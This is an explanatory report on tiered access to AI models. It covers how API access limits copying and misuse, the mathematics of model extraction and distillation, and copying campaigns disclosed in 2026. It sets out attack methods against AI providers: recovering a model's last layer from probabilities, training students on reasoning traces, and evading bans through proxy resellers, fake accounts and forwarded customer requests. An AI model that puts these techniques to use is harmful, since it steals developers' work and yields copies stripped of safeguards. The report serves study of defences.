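# Tiered access to AI models as a way to limit copying and misuse

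## What are access tiers, and what are they meant to prevent?

An access tier is a level of access to an AI model, with its own conditions on who may use the model and for what. A company that has trained a model can keep it for its own staff, offer it through a chat window, let other firms' software connect to it, or publish it for anyone to download. It can also do several of these at once, for different people on different terms.

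Access tiers are meant to limit two harms. Competitors can use a model's answers to build one with similar abilities, far more cheaply than starting from scratch. People can also use the model to prepare attacks, for instance on computer networks. A developer could prevent most of this by keeping the model entirely in-house, but then nobody outside the company would benefit from it, and outside researchers couldn't look for its faults.

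### The basic vocabulary

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run or change the model without the developer's involvement. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta. Its 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory when stored at one byte each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the processors needed to run the model that way at $200,000 or more, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company or a state.

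An *API* (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. For example, a shop's website might automatically send a customer's complaint through an API and receive a draft reply.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Output probabilities* are the likelihoods a model assigns to each possible next token. After "The soup is too", a model might give "hot" a likelihood of 55%, "salty" 30% and "thick" 5%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. A chat user sees only the token the system picked. Some APIs also show the most likely alternatives and their probabilities, so each request reveals more about the model.

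A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working through a task, before its final answer. For example, a model asked how many half-metre tiles will cover a floor of three metres by four might write that the floor needs six rows of eight, or 48 tiles, and that adding a tenth for breakage brings the total to 53. This working is the trace, and the final answer is "Buy 53 tiles".

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its own notes so that the model writes in the hospital's format. With a *fine-tuning API*, the hospital uploads the examples, and the provider does the training and keeps the weights.

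*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has published distilled versions of its reasoning model R1. The smaller ones run on a personal computer, while DeepSeek v3, the large model R1 is built on, needs about $256,000 worth of processors. *Unauthorised distillation* means distilling another company's model against that company's terms.

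### From internal use to public weights

Access to AI models varies more than the common labels "open" and "closed" suggest. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open, where the training data and code are also public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, uses a similar scale but makes fine-tuning through an API a separate level. The table below divides the middle of the scale more finely, since most of the argument about copying concerns those levels, and treats everything with downloadable weights as one level.

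| Level of access | What the user can do | What the provider can observe | Can the provider withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless employed by the developer | Everything its staff do, if it keeps logs | Yes, barring theft or a leak |
| Chat | Type requests and read answers | Requests, answers and account details | Yes, by closing the account |
| API returning text | Send requests from software, in bulk | The same, plus volume and timing; behind a reseller, only the reseller's account | Yes, though the user keeps the answers already saved |
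| API also returning probabilities or reasoning | See the likelihoods behind each token, or the steps behind an answer | The same as above | Yes, and it can hide the extra output while leaving the text |
| Fine-tuning API | Change the model's behaviour with new training examples | The training examples, and later requests to the changed model | Yes; it can stop new training and still run models already trained |
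| Hosted access to internals | Run analyses of the model's inner computations on the provider's machines | The code that users submit and the results they get back | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, change and pass on the model | At most the download itself | No |

Withdrawal is easy to picture with two models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought out in August 2025. One was a version of GPT-5, which customers reach through an API. OpenAI has announced that on 11 December 2026 it will stop answering standard API requests to that model. The other was gpt-oss-120b, which the company released as downloadable weights, and it will go on running for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A provider can also take away one level and leave the rest. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no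 new training jobs from anyone, although models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. (Fine-tuning as a service lives on elsewhere: according to the software company Tessl, business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms.)

The column on observation may overstate how well providers can monitor use. A provider sees the requests that pass through its servers, but it may not see who sent them. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned, in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, that some services which pass requests on to many models automatically strip out information about the user. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which broadly favoured openness in its *Recommendations to the US Department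 of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024), acknowledged that closed models make monitoring possible but saw many obstacles to making it work in practice.

A level between the last two rows would let only approved people download the weights. Solaiman considered this kind of gate unreliable, since researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked just 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered the model on its own servers. The company had planned to release the weights later.

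Risk and usefulness do not rise steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that talk of a "spectrum" suggests a steady rise. They describe access by which part of the model the developer shares, what people may do with that part, and which group of people gets it. The third is not in the table, yet it can matter as much as the others. A developer might block certain security questions from the public but allow them from vetted professionals using the same API, and might give a researcher a deeper view of the internals than any paying customer gets. Kembery and colleagues also point out that someone with access to one part of a model can sometimes work out facts about another, as in copying through an API.

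### The case for structured access

The best-known argument for the tiers in the middle of the table is researcher Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Structured access means letting people use or study a model under technical and contractual limits, without giving them its weights. When Shevlane was writing, developers seemed to have two bad options. They could publish a model and lose all control over it, or withhold it, which prevented outsiders from using it or checking whether it was safe. Developers had withheld many of the most capable models of the time.

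Shevlane's main example in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that outsiders could reach only through an API. As he describes it, this arrangement gave OpenAI powers that it would have lost by publishing the weights. OpenAI could set rules, such as a ban on targeted political advertising, monitor how people used the model, and cut off those who broke the rules. If the model turned out to do serious harm that nobody had foreseen, OpenAI could limit what the model could do or withdraw it.

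The last of these is the most important. Shevlane connects it to the Collingridge dilemma, the old observation that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them. The developer of a hosted model can get around this by releasing the model, learning from what happens and then changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, so the flawed weights stay in circulation. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find another copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, since the risks cross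 borders, nobody can recall the weights, and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

Shevlane divided the controls in API access into two kinds, according to what he expected them to prevent. *Use controls* govern what people do with the model, through rules, monitoring and the power to close accounts. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version of it. An API provides much of this second kind automatically, because users cannot remove the refusals from a model whose weights are on someone else's server. A fine-tuning API weakens this protection somewhat. Users could also try to rebuild the model from its answers, which is known as model stealing, but Shevlane expected query limits to hold this in check.

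Structured access has drawbacks, some of which Shevlane acknowledged. It lets one company decide what everyone else may do with a powerful tool. He suggested giving such decisions to a neutral third party, and thought governments might step in later. A more recent proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), would have regulators run the tiers from the start. Some benefits of open weights are also hard to reproduce through an API. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and speakers of a language that no large company supports can adapt a model to their needs. A limited interface also restricts research, so Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* sets out to determine the least access that different kinds of safety research require.

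### Copying and misuse call for different limits

Shevlane's two groups of controls correspond roughly to the two harms. *Misuse* means using the model's answers to do damage, and *copying* means using them to give another model the same abilities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of access on each harm as a separate research question. That separation is right because the two look very different to the provider.

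Copying a model takes many requests, each of which can be ordinary. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported three campaigns to copy its Claude models, which together involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In one prompt, which Anthropic published in approximate form, the user asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, a request any office might make. The prompt was recognizable as part of a copying campaign because variants arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

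Misuse can take far fewer requests than copying. Someone planning an attack may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, and a handful of answers could supply them. The danger depends on what those answers contain and what the person reading them intends to do. The signs are not always obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes split a harmful task into small steps that each look innocent, so a provider has to read one person's requests together. Detecting a copying campaign requires comparing requests across thousands of accounts that are made to look unrelated.

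If a provider allowed each account 100 requests a day, sending 16 million requests would take about 438 years through one account but less than a week through 24,000. Someone who needs only five dangerous answers could get them in a morning with a single account. A quota therefore doesn't stop this kind of misuse, and it slows copying only if the provider can also tell when many accounts belong to one customer. Shevlane's expectation about query limits depends on the provider being able to do this, and Anthropic's figures suggest that providers often can't. The figures work out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a keen honest user could easily reach.

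A filter on dangerous content, by contrast, may well stop the person with five questions, but it correctly lets the data-analyst prompt through every time.

Some limits address both copying and misuse. Checking who customers are makes it harder to open thousands of fake accounts and riskier to ask for help with a crime. Hiding the reasoning trace deprives a copier of useful training material, and Kembery and colleagues thought that revealing such traces might also make a model's safeguards easier to get around. These measures also burden honest users, who may have to complete paperwork or accept answers they can no longer check.

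Copying can also lead to misuse. Anthropic argues that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A copy learns from the answers its maker collects, and a maker who wants coding skill has little reason to collect refusals. Whether the copy will help with an attack depends on what safeguards its maker adds. If that maker publishes the weights, the original provider's filters, quotas and bans do not apply to anyone who uses the copy.

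## What can be copied from a model through its API?

Someone with only API access to a model might try to copy its weights, or to copy its behaviour by training another model to give similar answers. Researchers have recovered all the weights of very simple models through an API, but only a small fraction of the weights of large language models. Copying behaviour works much better, and it is what AI companies mean when they complain about distillation.

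### Recovering the weights

In 2016 Amazon and a smaller company, BigML, ran services that trained a small predictive model on a customer's data and then sold predictions from it through an API. A lender's model might take a borrower's age, income and debts and return a 83% chance of repayment. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that anyone buying the predictions could work out the model. One common type, logistic regression, computes the probability $p$ from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ like this:

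$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The attacker chooses the inputs and the service returns the probability $p$, so each request gives one linear equation in the $n$ weights and the constant $b$. The attacker can solve for all of them with $n+1$ well-chosen requests. Tramèr and colleagues extracted two models from Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 requests. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, so the larger extraction cost about 15 cents. The researchers found that returning only the predicted outcome ("will repay"), without the percentage, slowed extraction but did not prevent it.

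This doesn't work on a whole language model, which passes its input through dozens of layers with billions of weights, and no tidy set of equations connects those weights to the answers. The last layer is an exception. It turns the model's internal state, a list of $d$ numbers called $h$, into a score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

$W$ is a grid of weights with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. If $d$ is 1,024, every list of scores the model can produce is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 lists, even though each contains tens of thousands of numbers. Someone who collects a few thousand lists can find $d$ by counting how many are linearly independent, and can reconstruct $W$ up to an unknown change of coordinates.

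In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues copied the last layer of OpenAI's models ada and babbage for under $20. They found that the models' internal states are 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long. They also found the length for the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that copying its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack worked because the API both displayed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users move chosen tokens up the ranking. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. OpenAI, for instance, stopped letting users' adjustments affect the displayed probabilities.

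The last layer can't work without the ones below it, so nobody could have used what the attack recovered to run GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the attack did reveal a fact about the model's design that OpenAI had kept secret.

### Imitating the behaviour

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so it doesn't require the teacher's weights. A small student may perform almost as well as its teacher, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. How much the student can learn from each output depends on what the provider reveals.

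Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each position $t$ it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$, and the student, looking at the same prompt and the same text so far, gives it a probability $q_t(v)$. If the copier can see all of the teacher's probabilities, training can reduce the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

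$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) popularised distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The loss is zero only when the two models' outputs match on every token.

If the copier sees only text, training can reduce the *negative log-likelihood*, which is large when the student considered the teacher's actual words improbable:

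$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t(y_t)$$

Take the soup from the previous section. The teacher's probabilities for the next token were 55% "hot", 30% "salty", 5% "thick" and 10% for everything else. Say the student's are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Treating "everything else" as a single token, the divergence is

$$0.55\ln\tfrac{0.55}{0.40} + 0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.20} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.20} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.20} \approx 0.16$$

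One training step on this loss raises the student's probabilities for "hot" and "salty" and lowers its probability for "thick". A copier who sees only text gets a single word. If that word is "hot", the loss is $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$, and training makes "hot" more likely but gives the student no information that "salty" was a good second choice.

Over many samples, though, training on the teacher's text has the same effect as training on its probabilities. If the teacher draws its words in proportion to its probabilities, the text loss averages 1.23, which is the divergence of 0.16 plus 1.07 for the teacher's own randomness. The student can't reduce the 1.07, so it can lower the average text loss only by lowering the divergence. Hiding probabilities therefore makes the copier collect more answers, but in principle the student still learns the same thing.

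Matching full probabilities is also impractical against a commercial model. It requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, while an API typically shows only a handful, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Developers can do it with their own models or with open-weight ones. Copying other models means training on the text they produce, which *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes as common practice. A chat window would supply that text, but an API is far more convenient for collecting it in large amounts.

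### The teacher as grader

Instead of collecting the teacher's answers, a copier can have the student write its own and ask the teacher to mark them. The marks then drive *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries each task many times and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a simplified form, with $n$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at one task, marks $r_i$ and an average mark $\bar r$, the loss is

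$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)\,\ln q(y_i)$$

This loss is the same as the text loss, except that the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the weighting. If the teacher scores four draft replies to an angry customer 8, 5, 4 and 3 out of ten, subtracting the average of 5 gives weightings of 3, 0, −1 and −2. Training then makes the first reply more likely, leaves the second unchanged and makes the other two less likely.

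A provider can't stop a copier from training a student model on the teacher's scores by hiding the reasoning trace, because the copier needs only the scores. The student may even write better answers than the teacher would have, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But the student has to produce something decent before there is anything to reward.

In mathematics and programming, the copier often doesn't need a model to grade answers, because software can check them. The teacher model is more useful there for inventing exercises. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that some prompts in the copying campaigns it had found were meant to collect good answers, while others were meant to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

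OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect on 20 November 2026, explicitly ban using its models to write exercises, grade or rank answers, or select training data for a model meant to replace them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The ban also covers people who do this for someone else.

| What the copier wants to do | What it takes | Lowest level of access that provides it |
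|---|---|---|
| Recover the last layer | Probabilities across the whole vocabulary, pieced together from many requests | API returning probabilities |
| Match the teacher's full probabilities | Every probability at every position | Usually downloadable weights |
| Train on the teacher's answers | Text | Chat, or an API for large volumes |
| Train on the teacher's working | Reasoning traces, or summaries of them | Chat or an API that shows the reasoning |
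| Use the teacher as a grader | A mark for each answer | Chat, or an API for large volumes |

### Does the student learn ability or only style?

For a while, the best evidence suggested that imitation copied a model's style more than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, which are easy to notice in a hurry. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily.

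The same paper also reports that narrow imitation worked where broad imitation of a chatbot had failed. When the researchers trained the students on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question, the students improved substantially on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model, the general-purpose model that fine-tuning starts from, than from more imitation data.

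Base models have since become much better, and the training data is also different. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave conclusions, while reasoning models write out the steps, and a student model can learn from every step. In the floor tile example from the previous section, a student trained only on "Buy 53 tiles" has to predict the number directly from the question. The trace divides the problem into a count of rows, a multiplication and an allowance for breakage, each easy to predict from the one before.

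In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 27% to 50%, before they added a technique for making it think longer. Google had been showing those traces to users but later hid them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation was the likely reason.

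A thousand examples probably taught the model to use what it already knew, by working at length and checking itself, since they were too few to teach it much mathematics. This fits the emphasis Gudibande and colleagues put on the base model.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports a larger comparison, using two copies of a base model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one copy with extensive reinforcement learning and the other only on about 800,000 examples prepared with its far larger model R1. On the same competition, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47% and the distilled copy scored 73%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model with full access to the traces, so the result shows what distillation can do under good conditions.

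In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, by contrast, reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. Their teacher model had at most 14 billion weights, so there was less to learn from it than from R1, which may explain much of the disagreement. More usefully, they found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

The proposed explanation is that distillation widens the range of approaches a student model tries, and reinforcement learning then concentrates on the ones that work. The text loss heavily penalizes the student for treating anything the teacher wrote as nearly impossible, so the student spreads its probability over more approaches. It makes more mistakes on a single try but is more likely to solve the problem at least once in many tries. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. With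 16 attempts per problem, there will almost never be a success for reinforcement learning to reward. If distillation raises the rate to one in 20, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 56%.

Imitation still has limits. Interconnects points out that a teacher's outputs can make a student worse. The student also trains only on text the teacher wrote, so it sees no examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes. Reinforcement learning also helps here, since the student learns from its own attempts. Finally, a few thousand worked problems can't contain the millions of obscure facts that a large model learned from its original training data.

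### How much the full reasoning trace adds

Most large providers now show users a summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the full trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they do this because the trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Two companies have measured what copiers lose when they have only the summary.

Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with automated tests to check each fix. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports that the student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. Summaries were still enough to train a student that is useful for programming.

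OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a distillation test focused on security. A teacher model of the same class as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces, and both then received light reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another test of security skill. The scores below, which 日本時事新聞 took from OpenAI's charts, are for students allowed about 520,000 tokens per task, by a weighted count.

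| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces scored higher each time, but reinforcement learning improved both students more than the traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the student trained on summaries from almost nothing to 30.6%, far above the other student's score before its own reinforcement learning. When OpenAI cut the allowance to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to think at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of ability, and says it will repeat the test with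 other students and training methods.

Javaheri and colleagues are more pessimistic about summaries as a way to limit copying. To compare summaries with full traces, they used a teacher model whose traces were available and a 3-billion-weight student model from Meta's Llama family. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on material derived from summaries did about as well as one trained on the traces themselves. They also improved a student's reasoning using summaries and answers from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

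OpenAI's results only partly agree with that. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the students from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. The two experiments differ in subject, in how the students used the summaries and probably in how much reinforcement learning they got, so both results may hold in their own settings. School and competition mathematics may be easier to reconstruct from an outline than an attack on a browser, where one wrong detail can ruin the attempt. A copier with a large budget for reinforcement learning would probably lose less from the missing traces than the SWE-bench scores suggest, though how much less is unclear.

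### Why ability transfers and safeguards may not

The loss functions above cover only the prompts that the copier chose to send. If the copier sends 100,000 prompts about programming, training makes the student more like the teacher at programming, but the loss does not include how the teacher would have responded to a request for help in making a pathogen. If the collected responses happen to include refusals, anyone cleaning the data will remove those first.

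Ability depends much less on the subject of the training data. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the goal is to repair it or to break in. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence of this. The teacher did programming and defensive security tasks, and the students' scores on a test of exploiting flaws depended on how much of the teacher's reasoning they had seen. Anthropic has reported the same pattern more broadly, with students gaining ability in dangerous domains from data that hardly mentions those domains. This is a problem for any provider hoping to keep dangerous skills out of copies by blocking dangerous questions, because the copier may never need to ask one.

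Copying a model sometimes transfers its caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly, including its refusals, adopted some of its caution along with its style and produced less toxic text than before. Developers who copy a model can also add their own safeguards, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that developers have released copied models without safeguards to match their abilities.

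### What a copy might cost

Suppose a copier wants 100,000 answers of 8,000 tokens each from Claude Opus 5.5, using 500-token prompts, with no discounts or wasted answers. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the September 2026 list price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the copier then uses the answers to train a student model with 70 billion weights, going through the data three times. Training would take six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and each processor would perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $4 an hour.

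| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 million tokens at $20 per million | $16,000 |
| Prompts | 50 million tokens at $4 per million | $200 |
| Training the student | 700 processor-hours at $4 | $2,800 |
| Total | | $19,000 |

The actual cost would be higher. Providers charge for hidden reasoning, so 8,000 hidden tokens before each answer would add $16,000. A copier would also discard bad answers, lose accounts and need several training runs. Using the teacher to grade the student's work costs less because input is cheaper than output. The teacher could read 800 million tokens of that work for $3,200 and would write almost nothing.

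DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published cost figures for doing the work independently. It put the computing cost of turning its base model, V3, into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, and the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. The hypothetical copier's $19,000 is about a fifteenth of the R1 figure. Like the R1 figure, it excludes the cost of a base model, but the copier could download an open-weight one for free.

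That ratio depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Interconnects notes that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, came to 20 billion tokens. Buying that much output from Opus 5.5 at list price would cost $400,000, more than DeepSeek's computing bill for R1. A serious copier may therefore save little on the final training run. The larger savings come from avoiding the failed experiments, the work of building exercises by hand and the months of waiting that the teacher's developer has already been through. Anthropic says that copiers match frontier abilities in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money.

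A copier could not get a second Opus 5.5 for $19,000. The Frontier Model Forum says that the abilities of a student model, which is trained on another model's outputs, depend partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power is available for training. A copier who trained a good base model on 100,000 answers about programming could expect it to become much better at programming, while its knowledge of everything else stayed the same.

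## What is known about large-scale copying of commercial models?

Most of the public evidence about large-scale copying comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. All three blame Chinese companies, and none has published the records outsiders would need to check its claims. Their accounts are detailed enough to show how copiers get past access limits, but are much weaker evidence of how useful the copying was.

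### The disclosures of 2026

As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI warned US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic published its count of 16 million exchanges. About four-fifths came from MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai. Most of the rest came from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and less than 1% came from DeepSeek.

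Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable is Anthropic's strongest line of models open to the general public. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat every closed model on a popular ranking for web programming.

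The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in their advisory of 8 September. They named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) and said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies quantified the copying only roughly, as billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

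Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. The volumes it reports total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, ran the largest campaign Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

On 30 September OpenAI reported a much smaller operation aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

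| Disclosed | Company | Period | Volume | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| 23 February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| 23 February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
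| 10 September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| 10 September | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers |
| 10 September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers |
| 10 September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, cleaning of data, security skills |
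| 10 September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading of answers |
| 10 September | SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Transcripts of other people's use |
| 10 September | MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Transcripts of other people's use |
| 30 September | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" of the activity | July 2026 | 16,000 prompts in the two days counted | Reasoning traces |

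The rows cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks average about 860,000 a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. If DeepSeek continued at that rate for longer than Anthropic measured, the gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks.

Copying has probably grown since February, but Anthropic improved its detection in the same months, so some of the jump may be traffic it would previously have missed.

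### How copiers got around the access limits

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Copiers mostly reached Claude through *proxy resellers*, services that resell access to a model through accounts they control, which hides who the real user is. In China these are called "transfer stations". The resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

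Banning the accounts didn't achieve much. Alibaba began with nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that resellers earn money on every request they pass along, so they will keep opening accounts as long as the business is profitable and the legal risk is negligible.

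Several of the campaigns kept the use of each account low. On its peak day, Alibaba sent about 850 exchanges per account, which a strict quota might catch, though a programmer running several coding agents could reach that number too. Moonshot once sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six a day per account. The suspicious prompts OpenAI counted averaged four per user over two days. No quota that honest customers would accept could stop traffic at the last two rates.

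The copiers also used several routes at once. Claude is available through Anthropic's own API and through other companies' cloud platforms, and some services combine many developers' models behind a single interface. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies spread their requests over all of these and switched automatically when one route closed. Each provider saw only part of the traffic. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, because this was cheaper than paying for each request.

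In some cases the prompts came from the copier's own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to collect reasoning traces for training. DeepSeek singled out customers using coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model and then replayed their sessions through Claude to make training data.

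Forwarded requests also lack the repetition that made the February campaigns detectable. They come from real people with varied problems, so they train a student model on what customers actually ask for. The forwarding exposed those people's secrets to a foreign company. One forwarded session contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediary services that logged users' conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to it. The reseller offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's or anyone else's, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its purpose was to harvest conversations. A perfect identity check on SenseTime would not have prevented its purchases, because SenseTime didn't need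 an account to make them. To prevent them, Anthropic would have had to control what every intermediary kept.

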